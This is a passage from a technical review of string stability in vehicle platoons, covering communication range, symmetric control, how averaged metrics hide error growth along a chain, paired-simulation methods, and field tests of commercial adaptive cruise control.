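Darbha and colleagues also calculate how much the time gap can shrink when a car receives data from several cars ahead. With positions and speeds from $r$ predecessors, a gap of $4\tau_0/(1+r)$ is enough for string stability. With their accelerations as well, the gap can approach $2\tau_0/(1+r)$. The table applies these formulas to a lag of 0.5 seconds and a speed of 108 km/h, and excludes the standstill gap.

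| Data each car uses | Shortest time gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Also the acceleration of the car ahead | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Position and speed of three cars ahead | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Position, speed and acceleration of two cars ahead | 0.33 s | 10 m |
| Position, speed and acceleration of three cars ahead | 0.25 s | 7.5 m |

Acceleration data from two predecessors helps a car as much as positions and speeds from five. Darbha and colleagues recommend listening to two or three nearby cars, since each additional one brings a smaller benefit and puts more load on the radio channel. They also find that data from the car directly ahead and the $r$-th car ahead allows the same minimum gap as data from all $r$ cars. These figures assume that messages arrive instantly. *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) derives a minimum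 time gap that depends on message delay.

All of this applies to cars that keep a time gap. For cars that keep a constant distance, Darbha and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the platoon is string unstable if each car uses data from only a fixed number of cars ahead, however large that number is. *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control* (Middleton and Braslavsky, 2010) gives conditions under which a limited forward and backward communication range implies string instability.

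A recent result appears to contradict this. Mudhangulla and Anubi (2026), in *Generalized String-Stability Criteria for Consensus Protocols*, study rules by which each agent moves towards the states of the $r$ agents ahead of it. They conclude that string stability is achievable if and only if $r \ge 2$. In their model a disturbance spreads according to

$$X_i = \Phi\,(X_{i-1} + X_{i-2} + \dots + X_{i-r}),$$

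and for slow changes $\Phi = 1/r$, whatever the gains. Their criterion is that $|\Phi|$ be at most 1 at every frequency. With two predecessors, each contributes a half, and Mudhangulla and Anubi take this as attenuation.

But the follower adds the two halves together, so if both cars ahead slowly drift 1 metre off, it drifts 1 metre off too. Mudhangulla and Anubi acknowledge that their criterion isn't identical to the usual condition on the response from leader to follower, and the difference matters. One of their simulated rules controls acceleration, with a gain of 0.2 on position and 1.5 on speed. In a long line under this rule, the worst swing still grows by about 2.3 percent per car when each car responds to two predecessors, compared with about 6.4 percent when it responds to one.

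Their simulations show errors dying out along a line of 20 followers when $r$ is 2 or 3, but this is compatible with slow growth. At 2.3 percent per car, the worst swing is only about 1.6 times larger after 20 cars, with a period of around 20 seconds, so it would be easy to miss in the response to a single brief impulse. The result is better read as support for Wu and colleagues' finding that a longer communication range reduces the effect of disturbances in a platoon of a given length.

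### Looking both ways

A car can also measure the gap behind it with its own sensors, without radio. In a symmetric design, it reacts equally strongly to both gaps, as if springs of equal stiffness connected the cars. A follower that gets too close to the car ahead then also gets a push forward from the car behind, and it seems plausible that the two effects would limit errors.

The trouble shows up under steady pushes. Suppose a constant disturbance $d_i$ acts on each follower, and let $k$ be the acceleration that the controller commands per metre of error. Once the line settles, the forces on each car must balance:

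$$k\,e_i - k\,e_{i+1} + d_i = 0, \qquad k\,e_N + d_N = 0.$$

Working forward from the last car gives

$$e_i = -\frac{1}{k}\,(d_i + d_{i+1} + \dots + d_N).$$

The error in each gap depends on the disturbances to all the cars behind it, just as the coupling behind a locomotive carries the drag of the whole train. If a headwind pushes equally on every follower, the error in the first gap is proportional to the number of followers. If it pushes only on the last one, all $N$ gaps have the same error, and the combined error (the square root of the sum of squares) is $\sqrt{N}$ times that of a single gap. Seiler and colleagues use this second case to prove that symmetric control can't keep the combined error within one fixed bound for platoons of every length.

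Seiler and colleagues' proof excludes controllers with integral action, which keep adding to the command for as long as an error lasts. Integral action removes steady errors, but they didn't know whether it also keeps the response to slow swings bounded. Farnam and Sarlette later settled this for digital controllers with a fixed update interval. Their impossibility result covers controllers that respond to vehicles both ahead and behind and have memory, including those with integral action.

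### Which assumptions matter

The theorem of Seiler and colleagues assumes linear, identical vehicles that keep a constant distance and measure only the gap ahead. Some assumptions matter more than others, and the simple model of a car, with one command and one position, matters little. *String Instabilities in Formation Flight* (2004), a companion paper by the same three researchers, extends the result to vehicles with many inputs and outputs, such as aeroplanes and helicopters.

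Farnam and Sarlette argue from symmetry that errors also grow under nonlinear controllers. The stepped push from the previous section widens all the gaps in the middle of the line at the same rate. The cars there all measure the same thing, so their identical controllers issue the same command. The cars then accelerate equally, which doesn't change how fast the gaps widen. The errors keep growing until the effects of the two ends reach the middle, which takes longer in a longer line.

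This argument guarantees only a small error. With updates every 0.1 seconds, data from one car on each side and a largest push of 1 m/s², at least half the gaps reach an error of about 3 centimetres in a line of 100 cars and 31 centimetres in a line of 1,000. In Farnam and Sarlette's simulation of a linear controller, the errors kept growing far beyond the guaranteed level. The argument also applies only when there are disturbances all along the line, whereas the linear theorem requires only a disturbance from the leader. Farnam and Sarlette report that a two-way controller with sufficiently unequal responses to the front and the back can be string stable when disturbances are confined to a few cars at the front.

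The assumption that all cars use identical controllers matters, but dropping it is of limited practical use. Wu and colleagues describe a design that achieves string stability with constant distances by giving each car different gains. The design also requires the leader's speed, and the gains must keep rising or keep falling along the line, so they become extreme in a long platoon. They cite a similar scheme without two-way control, in which the gains increase from each car to the next.

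Practical systems usually drop the assumption of relative measurements. A time-gap controller uses the car's own speed over the road, which any car can measure easily. Strong air drag would help for the same reason, since it depends on a vehicle's own speed and not on its neighbours, but it would waste fuel.

Finally, the theorem depends on a car's controls setting its acceleration. If a controller could set the speed directly, at $k$ times the spacing error, the multiplier would be $k/(s+k)$, which never exceeds 1. But the car would then settle $v/k$ metres too far back at speed $v$. This distance grows with speed and is equivalent to a time gap of $1/k$ seconds.

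## How averages conceal growth along a chain

A link gain above 1 means errors grow along a platoon, but someone measuring the platoon's performance may not notice. A test drive produces a spacing error for every car at every moment, and the easiest way to summarise these errors is to average them. The argument that an average can miss the growth has three premises.

1. In a platoon that lacks string stability, the error that a disturbance causes depends on a car's position, and the largest errors are at one end, usually the back.
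2. An average depends only on the total of the errors and how many there are, so it stays the same if the errors trade places.
3. The largest errors are often a small part of what goes into the average, because few cars are near the back, disturbances are rare, only some disturbances grow, or most of the platoons tested are short.

It follows that a low average error is compatible with errors that grow along the chain, so it can't by itself establish string stability.

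The first premise holds only for a chain with a front and a back. Bamieh and colleagues analyse identical vehicles arranged in a ring, with random disturbances of equal strength on all of them. Every vehicle has the same variance, so an average over vehicles hides no differences between them. The second premise is true of any average. The third depends on the platoon and the test, and does not always hold.

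### Averages over vehicles

The numbers in this example are invented, except where noted. The disturbance is a regular swing at one frequency, and "error" means the size of the resulting swing in spacing. In fleet A, the first follower has an error of 0.1 metres and every link has a gain of 1.21, which is the peak gain of the controller from the previous section. In fleet B, the first follower has an error of 0.3 metres and every link has a gain of 0.9. Fleet A has the smaller first error but the larger gain, in line with the trade-off that Seiler and colleagues describe.

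If the first error is $e_1$ and every link gain is $g$, follower $n$ has an error of $e_1 g^{n-1}$, and the average over $N$ followers is

$$\bar e = \frac{e_1}{N}\cdot\frac{g^N-1}{g-1}.$$

| Followers | Average error, A | Average error, B | Last car's error, A | Last car's error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 m | 0.25 m | 0.21 m | 0.20 m |
| 8 | 0.21 m | 0.21 m | 0.38 m | 0.14 m |
| 20 | 1.05 m | 0.13 m | 3.7 m | 0.04 m |

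With eight followers, the average errors in A and B differ by less than a millimetre, but the last car's error is more than two and a half times as large in A as in B. With five followers, A's average is clearly better. Squaring the errors before averaging gives large ones more weight, but it hardly helps here. With eight followers, the root-mean-square error is 0.23 metres in A and 0.22 metres in B. Team return is also a sum or average over members.

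An average can hide a growing error because it divides the total by the number of cars. Stüdli and colleagues show that if the combined error of all the cars stays below the same limit at every platoon length, the last car's error does too, since it is part of the total. A bounded average does not guarantee this. If one car in a platoon of $N$ is $0.2N$ metres out of place and the rest are in place, the average error is 0.2 metres at every length, even though that one car's error grows with $N$.

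A controller that minimises total error can still perform poorly. Bamieh and colleagues discuss controllers that minimise the sum of the errors between neighbouring vehicles. As the platoon gets longer, these controllers develop slow, poorly damped waves that span many vehicles. This is a failure of coherence rather than string stability.

### Averages over time

Suppose now that disturbances occupy 1 percent of driving time, and that in both fleets the average error is 0.2 metres for the rest of it. With twenty followers, the overall average in fleet A is

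$$0.01 \times 1.05 + 0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.209 \text{ metres}.$$

In fleet B it is 0.199. The last car's error during a disturbance is about 90 times larger in A than in B, but the averages differ by about a centimetre.

An average error of 0.209 metres limits any one car's error only very loosely. If a single car accounted for the entire total during the disturbances, its error could be as large as $0.209 \times 20 / 0.01$, or about 418 metres. The root-mean-square error, which is 0.25 metres in A and 0.20 in B, gives a tighter limit. By the same reasoning, no car's error can exceed about 11 metres. Averaging only over the periods with a disturbance is simpler, and gives the 1.05 metres again.

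Averaging signed errors over fixed periods hides even more, because the errors of a car that is alternately too close and too far back cancel out. Fleet A's controller most amplifies swings with a period of 6.8 seconds. A one-minute average retains at most 3.6 percent of such a swing, so the last car's 3.7-metre swing shrinks to 13 centimetres or less.

In a supply chain, a shop that reacts to a small rise in sales by ordering a lot more stock passes on a larger variation than it received, and its supplier may do the same. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Yao, Duan and Huo (2021), in *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects*, measured it using seven months of daily records for 487 products from 71 supermarkets and their distribution centre, all owned by the same Chinese chain. They divided the variance of each store's orders by the variance of its customers' demand, so a ratio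 above 1 means amplification. The average ratio was 7.70 with daily data, but when they added up the same records over longer periods, it fell to 1.55 for one week, 1.09 for two weeks and 0.66 for four weeks. Someone with only the four-week figures would conclude that the stores smoothed demand.

The size of the drop depends on the measure. Yao and colleagues had to estimate demand from sales, because nobody records what customers wanted but couldn't find. When they compared orders with recorded sales instead of estimated demand, the ratio fell from 20.64 to 9.95, still far above 1. The supply chain manager at the distribution centre told them the firm had "never worried about" the effect.

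*Bullwhip Effect Measurement and Its Implications* (Chen and Lee, 2012) had already shown mathematically that measuring over long periods can mask amplification, and that combining products or locations sometimes does too. Combining stores can still be appropriate when they order at different times, because the swings in their orders partly cancel out and the distribution centre faces a smoother total. This doesn't happen in a platoon, because each car has to react to the particular car ahead of it.

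### Averages over types of disturbance

Seiler and colleagues' controller amplifies some swings and damps others. Its transfer function gives a link gain of 1.01 at 0.1 radians per second, 1.21 at 0.93, 0.78 at 3, 0.44 at 5 and 0.14 at 10. The average of these five gains is 0.72, which makes the controller look as if it damps disturbances well.

Over twenty links, the second swing grows 45-fold, the first grows by about a fifth, and the other three almost vanish. The average of the five twenty-link gains is about 9. It matters whether one averages before or after the disturbances have travelled down the chain, because an average of single-link gains includes frequencies that barely reach the back of the platoon.

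Tests with random noise also average over frequencies, though less visibly. If a random disturbance is equally strong at all frequencies, the variance it causes is proportional to the average of the squared gain over frequency. Bamieh and colleagues cite results showing that giving identical vehicles different controllers can't reduce this variance but can improve a platoon's worst-case gain. An engineer who looked only at the variance could therefore miss an improvement or a deterioration in the worst-case gain.

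Weighting frequencies by how often they occur has some merit, since a gain of 1.21 does no harm at a frequency that no real disturbance contains. Seiler and colleagues note that damping the low frequencies, where spacing errors have most of their energy, may be enough. A weighted average is a fair estimate of growth under typical conditions, but it doesn't rule out growth of a particular disturbance.

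### Averages over chain lengths

Averaging errors over platoons of several lengths can hide whether error grows with length. With three, five and eight followers, a tester might find average errors of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.21 metres in fleet A and 0.27, 0.25 and 0.21 metres in fleet B. A's errors rise with length and B's fall, but A seems a third better because its overall mean is 0.16, compared with 0.24 for B. Adding a single test with twenty followers changes the means to 0.39 for A and 0.22 for B.

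The choice of platoon length can greatly affect the result of a field test. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests in which six automated cars with a 1.5-second time gap followed a leader driving at constant speed, with human drivers mixed in to lengthen the platoon. In the platoon of seven vehicles, speed oscillations grew only slightly from front to back. With ten vehicles, the automated cars still damped the growth considerably, but with thirteen and twenty they had no significant effect. The mix of vehicles changed along with the length, because the number of automated cars stayed at six while their share of the followers fell from all of them to less than a third. Isolating the effect of length requires keeping the mix the same.

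### Whether growth shows up anyway

There is an obvious objection to all this. Geometric growth gets large very quickly, so it should eventually dominate any average, however diluted.

An average can reveal error growth if the chain is long, the disturbance lasts for most of the measurement, and the tester looks at how the average changes with length. With twenty followers and a constant disturbance, fleet A's average is eight times fleet B's, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the average error stays below a limit $c$ at every length, the last car's error in a chain of length $N$ can be at most $cN$. That allows growth in proportion to length but rules out geometric growth.

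The objection is much weaker for platoons of realistic length with occasional disturbances, because cars reach their physical limits before the growth raises the average much. At the frequency in the example, Seiler and colleagues' controller turns the last car's 3.7-metre error into a commanded acceleration of about 7.9 m/s², close to the hardest a car can brake. At that point, with disturbances 1 percent of the time, fleet A's overall average is only 4 percent above its undisturbed level. In a longer platoon, the brakes couldn't produce the commanded deceleration, and the geometric formula would no longer apply.

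Growth in real traffic can also slow along the line. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) recorded the position and speed of 25 human-driven cars ten times a second on a road in Hefei, China, behind a leader who tried to hold a constant speed. When the leader drove slowly, the standard deviation of each car's speed rose almost in a straight line from front to back. At higher speeds, it rose more and more gradually. In their simulations, four standard traffic models instead produced curves that got steeper towards the back. They point out that this steepening can't continue for ever, since a car's speed can't fall below zero or exceed its maximum.

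The growth was still serious. Speeds near the back varied by more than 20 km/h, and some cars occasionally stopped completely while the leader was driving at about 15 km/h. But growth that flattens out raises an average much less than geometric growth would, so it may not be obvious from the average.

### Stable platoons with poor averages

Conversely, a platoon can have a poor average and still be string stable. Suppose a sensor fault makes every car follow 1 metre too far back. The average error is 1 metre, but a disturbance doesn't grow along the chain. Fleet B with five followers is a less extreme case. Its average is worse than A's, but its errors shrink from each follower to the next.

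A less stable platoon can also score better on averages that measure something other than spacing. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, oscillations grew less in platoons with a larger share of automated cars, but those platoons had a lower density and carried fewer vehicles per hour. Ranking the platoons by average flow alone would have put the ones with more human drivers first. This result applies to the 1.5-second gap used in the tests, and a shorter gap might have changed both flow and stability.

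### Measures that reveal growth

The most direct remedy is to report the position profile, which is the size of the error at each place in the chain. With eight followers, the errors are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.38 metres in fleet A, and 0.30, 0.27, 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.14 metres in fleet B. Both fleets have the same average error, but the error grows along the chain in fleet A and shrinks in fleet B.

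A rising profile doesn't show why errors grow. Suppose every link gain is 1 and every driver adds independent variations of the same size. The variances then add up, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of position and is five times as large at the 25th car as at the first. This curve flattens towards the back, like those Jiang and colleagues measured, even though no link amplifies the variations. The profile can also rise because a nervous driver happens to be near the back. Jiang and colleagues ran their experiment with the cars in two orders, which helps separate the effect of position from that of the driver.

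The link gain compares neighbours directly. If all the cars are identical and respond only to the car ahead, two cars are enough to measure it. The link gain misses amplification that is too small to measure on one link but adds up over many, and it doesn't show whether other links compensate. When a car reacts to several others, the ratio between neighbours no longer measures only the effect of one car on the next, because part of the disturbance arrives by another route. If the follower adds variations of its own, a simple ratio of standard deviations overstates the gain.

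Researchers who study mixed traffic often use the head-to-tail gain, as *Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) does, because they can't control every driver but can still check whether a whole group damps disturbances. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) applies the head-to-tail condition to a car that slows down early to avoid adding to a jam ahead. That slowdown can start a second jam behind the car, so some of the following vehicles keep larger time gaps to prevent it. The condition determines how many vehicles must do this and how large their gaps must be. Some papers call head-to-tail stability "weak" string stability, but others use that term for something different, so the formula is worth checking.

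When the head-to-tail gain is the product of the link gains, it is itself a kind of average. *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) writes the stability condition as a sum of logarithms that must not exceed zero, and uses it to find how many human drivers one automated car can stabilise. If the automated car has a gain of 0.6 and each driver has a gain of 1.1, the car can compensate for five drivers but not six. With five, the product is 0.97 wherever the automated car is in the group. If it leads, no follower's swing is larger than the incoming one. If it comes last, the car just ahead of it has a swing 1.6 times as large as the incoming one. The head-to-tail gain doesn't show this difference because, like an average over vehicles, it doesn't depend on order.

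Both gains vary with frequency, so the tester should vary the leader's speed at many frequencies and report the worst gain over the sweep. A sweep can miss a narrow peak in the gain between two tested frequencies. Its result also holds only for swings of about the size tested, because a real car that damps a gentle swing may amplify a hard one. The worst gain bounds the energy of an error, not its peak, and it can overstate the growth in practice if nothing on the road excites that frequency.

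The last measure is how the worst error changes with $N$. Repeating the test at several lengths shows whether it levels off. Seiler and colleagues made this comparison for the gain from disturbances on all the cars to the errors of all the cars. In their platoon with data from the leader, this gain hardly changes with length, and their bound implies that it never exceeds about five times the largest effect that a push on one car has on that car's own spacing error.

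If the worst error keeps rising with platoon length, plotting it on a logarithmic scale against length can help distinguish geometric growth, which gives a straight line, from slower growth, which bends downwards. Stüdli and colleagues list a weaker property, "harmonic string stability", that allows errors to grow with length if the growth is slower than geometric. Testing a finite set of lengths cannot prove string stability, since growth of a percent or two per car is easy to miss in short platoons.

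### Running the same chain twice

In a simulation, the effect of one disturbance can be separated from everything else that happens. This works for any chain of agents, even when no one can write down a transfer function.

1. Run the chain with a fixed set of random numbers and record the state $x_i(t)$ of each agent $i$.
2. Run it again with the same random numbers but disturb one agent, for example by slowing the leader by 1 m/s for two seconds. Record the new states $x_i'(t)$.
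3. At each position, calculate the difference $d_i(t) = x_i'(t) - x_i(t)$ and its largest size, $D_i = \max_t |d_i(t)|$.
4. Repeat with other random numbers, other disturbances, other points of entry and other chain lengths.

The list of $D_i$ is a position profile for that disturbance alone. Dividing each $D_i$ by the one before it gives a link gain, and dividing the last by the first gives a head-to-tail gain. For vehicles, it's best to use speeds or spacing errors as the state rather than positions. If the leader permanently loses 2 metres, every follower also ends up 2 metres further back, so the differences in position would persist even in a platoon that worked perfectly.

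In a linear chain, each state is the sum of a response to the noise and a response to the disturbance. If two runs have the same noise and only one has the disturbance, subtracting one from the other leaves only the response to the disturbance. If the noise is independent instead, the difference between two results $X$ and $Y$ has variance $\text{var}[X] + \text{var}[Y]$. Suppose the disturbance shifts a car by 0.1 metres at some moment, and the car's ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Measuring the shift with a standard error of 1 centimetre would take about 800 pairs of independent runs, whereas one pair with matched noise gives the exact shift if the chain is linear.

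Two runs with the same random seed can still have different noise. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain why for models of epidemics, where small random differences can make a beneficial vaccine appear to increase disease. Most such simulations draw all their random numbers from one sequence. As soon as one run uses a number that the other doesn't, every later number may be used for a different purpose. In a platoon, the disturbed leader might trigger an emergency manoeuvre with a random duration, which takes one extra number. From then on, every car's sensor noise differs between the runs, and these differences aren't caused by the disturbance spreading.

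Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers, restarting the sequences from a known point at every time step, and assigning each agent a fixed place in them. The third car's radar noise at a given moment is then the same in both runs, whatever the other cars do. For events that involve two agents, such as a message from one car to another, they combine the two agents' numbers, so adding or removing an agent doesn't change the numbers for other pairs. This also lets researchers compare chains of different lengths under the same noise. In some applications, the method reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

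Two easy checks test whether the noise matches. All differences should be exactly zero before the disturbance starts. If cars respond only to cars ahead, the differences should also stay zero for every car ahead of the disturbed one.

Physicists have used paired runs since the 1980s, under the name "damage spreading", to test whether a small initial difference spreads. *An Objective Definition of Damage Spreading*, by Hinrichsen, Weitz and Domany, reports that two equally legitimate ways of simulating the same magnetic material gave different answers. This can happen because the statistics of a single run don't determine how the random choices in two runs correspond.

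For example, an agent might brake with a probability of 50 percent in the undisturbed run and 60 percent in the disturbed one. Both runs use the same random number $z$ between 0 and 1. If the program brakes whenever $z$ is below the braking probability, the two runs choose different actions 10 percent of the time. If it keeps that rule in the undisturbed run but brakes when $z$ is above 0.4 in the disturbed one, they differ 90 percent of the time, although the braking probabilities are still 50 and 60 percent.

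Hinrichsen and colleagues propose considering every procedure that meets certain conditions, for example that each copy must behave as it would alone. A system then belongs to one of three classes, depending on whether differences spread under all, none or only some of these procedures. Trying them all would be impractical for most chains. A simpler safeguard is to also check the average signed difference over many random seeds, which doesn't depend on how the two runs correspond, although shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If the average size of the differences grows along the chain but the average signed difference doesn't, the growth may come from the way the simulation assigns random numbers. One pair of runs isn't enough for a chain with random choices. *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, a review that covers damage spreading, also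 calls for averaging over many sets of random numbers.

A paired run measures the total effect on each agent but not how that effect reached it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) shows how to isolate the part that passes through particular agents. One example is a simulated hospital in which an AI system suggests treatments and a clinician can override them. A different suggestion may lead to a better outcome only because the clinician responds differently. To measure this, the method keeps the AI's original actions but has the clinician take the actions that would have followed the different suggestion. In a platoon where cars respond to both the leader and the car ahead, a similar replay could show which cars' reactions change a particular gap.

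The test also covers only the disturbances that someone tries. A small disturbance may die out in a chain where a large one would grow, for instance because only the large one brings the brakes to their limit. The test is also possible only in simulation, because nobody can repeat a real drive with the same gusts and sensor noise.

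## What tests of commercial cruise control found

Adaptive cruise control had been on sale for more than twenty years before anyone tested more than a few production cars for string stability. In their earlier study of a single electric car, Gunter and colleagues mention two previous studies. Bareket and colleagues measured three cars in 2003 and predicted substantial overshoots in speed and distance. Milanés and Shladover found string instability in a platoon of production cars in 2014. By mid-2018, 16 of the 20 best-selling cars in the United States offered adaptive cruise control.

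Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven more cars in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* and concluded that the systems were not string stable. The cars were all 2018 models, four from one manufacturer and three from another.

### Two cars at a time

Most of the testing used only two cars. A lead car changed speed on a schedule, and the test car followed it under adaptive cruise control at its shortest or longest following setting. In some runs the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph (89 and 79 km/h), holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In others it sped up and slowed down in steps of 5 mph, or slowed sharply by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds. Satellite receivers recorded both cars' positions and speeds over more than 1,200 miles of driving.

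Carmakers don't publish their control software, so Gunter and colleagues fitted a model to the recordings. It is the time-gap formula from the section on why errors grow, with a delay of $\tau$ seconds in what the car knows about the car ahead:

$$a(t) = k_1\,[g(t-\tau) - g_0 - t_h v(t)] + k_2\,[v_{\text{ahead}}(t-\tau) - v(t)].$$

For each car and setting, a search program looked for the five constants that best reproduced the follower's recorded speed. All fourteen fitted models were string unstable.

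The condition for time-gap controllers gives a rough check. For Vehicle A, a full-size sedan, the fit at the shortest setting was $k_1 = 0.052$, $k_2 = 0.338$ and $t_h = 0.819$ seconds, so

$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h = 0.035 + 0.554 \approx 0.59,$$

where string stability requires at least 2. With the same gains, the car would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds. Across all fourteen fits the left side ranges from 0.30 to 0.89, so none gets even halfway.

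This check ignores the delay, which was 0.95 seconds for Vehicle A. Including it in the derivation for very slow swings raises the requirement from 2 to $2 + 2\tau(k_2 + k_1 t_h)$, or about 2.7 for this car. A car that reacts late therefore needs a longer gap or stronger gains than the simple condition requires.

### Eight cars in a row

A model fitted to one follower is only indirect evidence about a platoon, so the team also tested a platoon. The leader was a modified Ford Escape with a computer that could control its braking precisely. Seven identical cars of type A followed with cruise control at the shortest following-distance setting. Once all eight cars were travelling steadily at 50 mph, the leader slowed quickly to 44 mph.

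Each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last one fell below 25 mph (40 km/h), the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, so the system switched off and the driver took over. A slowdown of 6 mph had become one of 25 mph after seven links, which gives an average link gain of

$$\left(\frac{25}{6}\right)^{1/7} \approx 1.23.$$

That is about the same as the peak gain of Seiler and colleagues' constant-distance controller, although these cars keep a time gap. The figure for these cars may be an underestimate, since the last car might have slowed further if the system had stayed on. A regular swing at the worst frequency would also grow more than a single slowdown, which mixes many frequencies. For a swing with a period of about 35 seconds, the fitted model of Vehicle A has a link gain of 1.28.

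The AA4CC group at the Czech Technical University reported a similar result from its own platoon of commercial cars. When the leader slowed from 60 to 50 km/h and then sped back up, cars near the tail slowed to as little as 30 km/h and then accelerated to about 80, the cruising speed their drivers had set.

### A good fit and a bad forecast

The model of Vehicle A fitted the two-car data closely. Its typical speed error was 0.09 m/s on the data used for fitting and between 0.10 and 0.36 m/s on the other runs. But when Gunter and colleagues used it to simulate the eight-vehicle test, the last car slowed only to about 34 mph, which was too fast for its cruise control to switch off.

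The simulated slowdown of about 16.5 mph corresponds to an average link gain of 1.16, compared with 1.23 on the road. A 6 percent error in one car's response is easy to miss in two-car data, but it compounds over seven links, so the real slowdown was about 50 percent larger than predicted. The fitting method gave little weight to brief overshoots because it minimised the average squared speed error over a whole run. For Vehicle A, the speed error was largest in the sudden dips, where accuracy mattered most.

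The car models also differed in how fast a disturbance grows. Gunter and colleagues simulated the same 6 mph slowdown in longer platoons of each car. Vehicle F and Vehicle C, a hybrid, are both string unstable, but a driver would notice the difference between them. With Vehicle F at its shortest setting, cruise control switched off in any platoon of more than four vehicles, while with Vehicle C it never switched off in platoons of up to 15.

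These rankings are fragile, however. For the journal version of the study, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020) refitted every model. Their conclusion about all seven cars stayed the same, but in the new simulation of Vehicle C at the shortest setting, the eighth car collided with the one ahead. The simulations leave out emergency braking, so a real car might not have crashed. Vehicle C brakes strongly and accelerates weakly, a difference that a linear model can't represent, and it had some of the largest fitting errors. Even after refitting, the model of Vehicle A still underestimated how much the disturbance grew in the eight-vehicle test.

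The evidence that commercial systems are string unstable is weaker at the longest following-distance settings than at the shortest. When researchers required a fitted model of one commercial system to be string stable, it matched the data 26 percent worse at the shortest setting but only 7 percent worse at the longest. Two-car data may therefore not distinguish well between a slightly unstable system and a slightly stable one.

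A real platoon can also be too short to reveal instability. At its longest following setting, the electric car in the earlier study by Gunter and colleagues damped swings with periods below about 53 seconds and amplified slower ones by at most 5 percent per car. In simulation, a sudden slowdown shrank along a platoon of 15 vehicles because the faster swings died out, so a test with 15 cars would have missed the instability. In platoons of more than about 30 vehicles, the slowdown grew again because the slower swings kept growing.

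### Flat ground and hills

*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) relies entirely on platoon measurements, which avoids the problems of model fitting. In October 2019, the team tested ten production cars, including three Teslas, two Audis and a Toyota, in several different orders at a proving ground in Hungary.

The first day's tests were on a nearly flat circular area. A robotic leader braked from 30 or 40 km/h, then returned to its original speed. Ciuffo and colleagues divided each follower's largest speed deviation by the first follower's. At the short gap setting, the median ratio more than doubled by the end of the platoon. At the medium setting it hardly changed, and at the long setting it fell to about half. This is some of the best evidence that production cars can damp a disturbance from the leader if they leave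 enough room.

The second day's tests were on a track with slopes and curves. The leader held a constant speed, so any disturbance came from the road. At one spot, where a downhill stretch turned uphill, the first car in a short-gap platoon slowed from 30 to 26 km/h while the last slowed to almost 10 km/h. The median ratio was above 1 at every gap setting, including the long one.

Ciuffo and colleagues conclude that the long setting isn't string stable under realistic conditions. Their measurements suggest that a bound on error growth fails when every vehicle is disturbed, but they don't show that each car amplifies the disturbance it receives, since the effects of a slope can add up without amplification. At the long setting, the disturbance grew mostly across the first few cars. The later cars, which met it on a different part of the slope, didn't add to it.

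In the same experiments, instability increased energy use and reduced the capacity advantage of short gaps. In short-gap platoons on the flat area, the last car used 35 to 71 percent more energy at the wheels than the leader, depending on the disturbance. After one disturbance of 20 km/h, the short-gap platoon carried 407 fewer vehicles an hour while speeding up than while slowing down, and its flow was then no better than that of the medium-gap platoon. The long-gap platoon's flow fell by only 4 vehicles an hour but was the lowest throughout. Nobody crashed, but drivers or automatic emergency brakes had to intervene several times. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that regulators set a minimum time gap.

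### Comparison with human drivers

Human drivers also amplify disturbances, as Jiang and colleagues' 25-car experiment showed, so these results don't prove that adaptive cruise control makes traffic worse. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial systems may amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, which would make the systems a net benefit, but they left that comparison to future work.

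Later evidence is mixed. Motoring Research's *Adaptive cruise control could kill the phantom traffic jam* describes closed-course experiments in which Ford and Vanderbilt University compared drivers with and without adaptive cruise control. Ford and Vanderbilt concluded that the system could reduce jams, though Ford has an obvious interest in that result. Zheng and colleagues' results for mixed platoons with a 1.5-second gap also support automation.

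By contrast, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) concludes that commercial systems often maintain stable traffic less well than people, but its support for this is thin. It cites a 2018 study that, by its own description, measured reaction times similar to those of human drivers and used them to predict the effect on stability. The 2018 researchers later tested five cars in a platoon and found much slower reactions of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, along with clear string instability.

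Ciuffo and colleagues included platoons of human drivers as a benchmark. On average, the cars accelerated and braked more gently under cruise control than under human control, but the extremes were larger under cruise control, especially in braking. Comparing only the averages would therefore have favored cruise control. The human drivers had some advantage, since they got radio warnings of dangerous situations ahead.

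Whether commercial cruise control does better than human drivers probably depends on the gap setting. There is little reason to think the shortest settings do better, and some reason to think longer ones do on level roads.

### Has any production system passed?

Korbmacher and colleagues compare three bodies of work: simulations, controlled experiments and observations on public roads. Many of the simulations are optimistic. In one, jams almost disappeared when 20 percent of cars had adaptive cruise control. Tests of real systems mostly found instability. In a trip of nearly 500 km on public roads, for instance, Knoop and colleagues found that platoons of more than three or four cars became too unstable. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and practice to slow responses, which they think manufacturers accept for the sake of a smooth and comfortable ride. (Their review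 gives the final slowdown in the eight-vehicle test as 19 mph, but that was the increase, from 6 to 25.)

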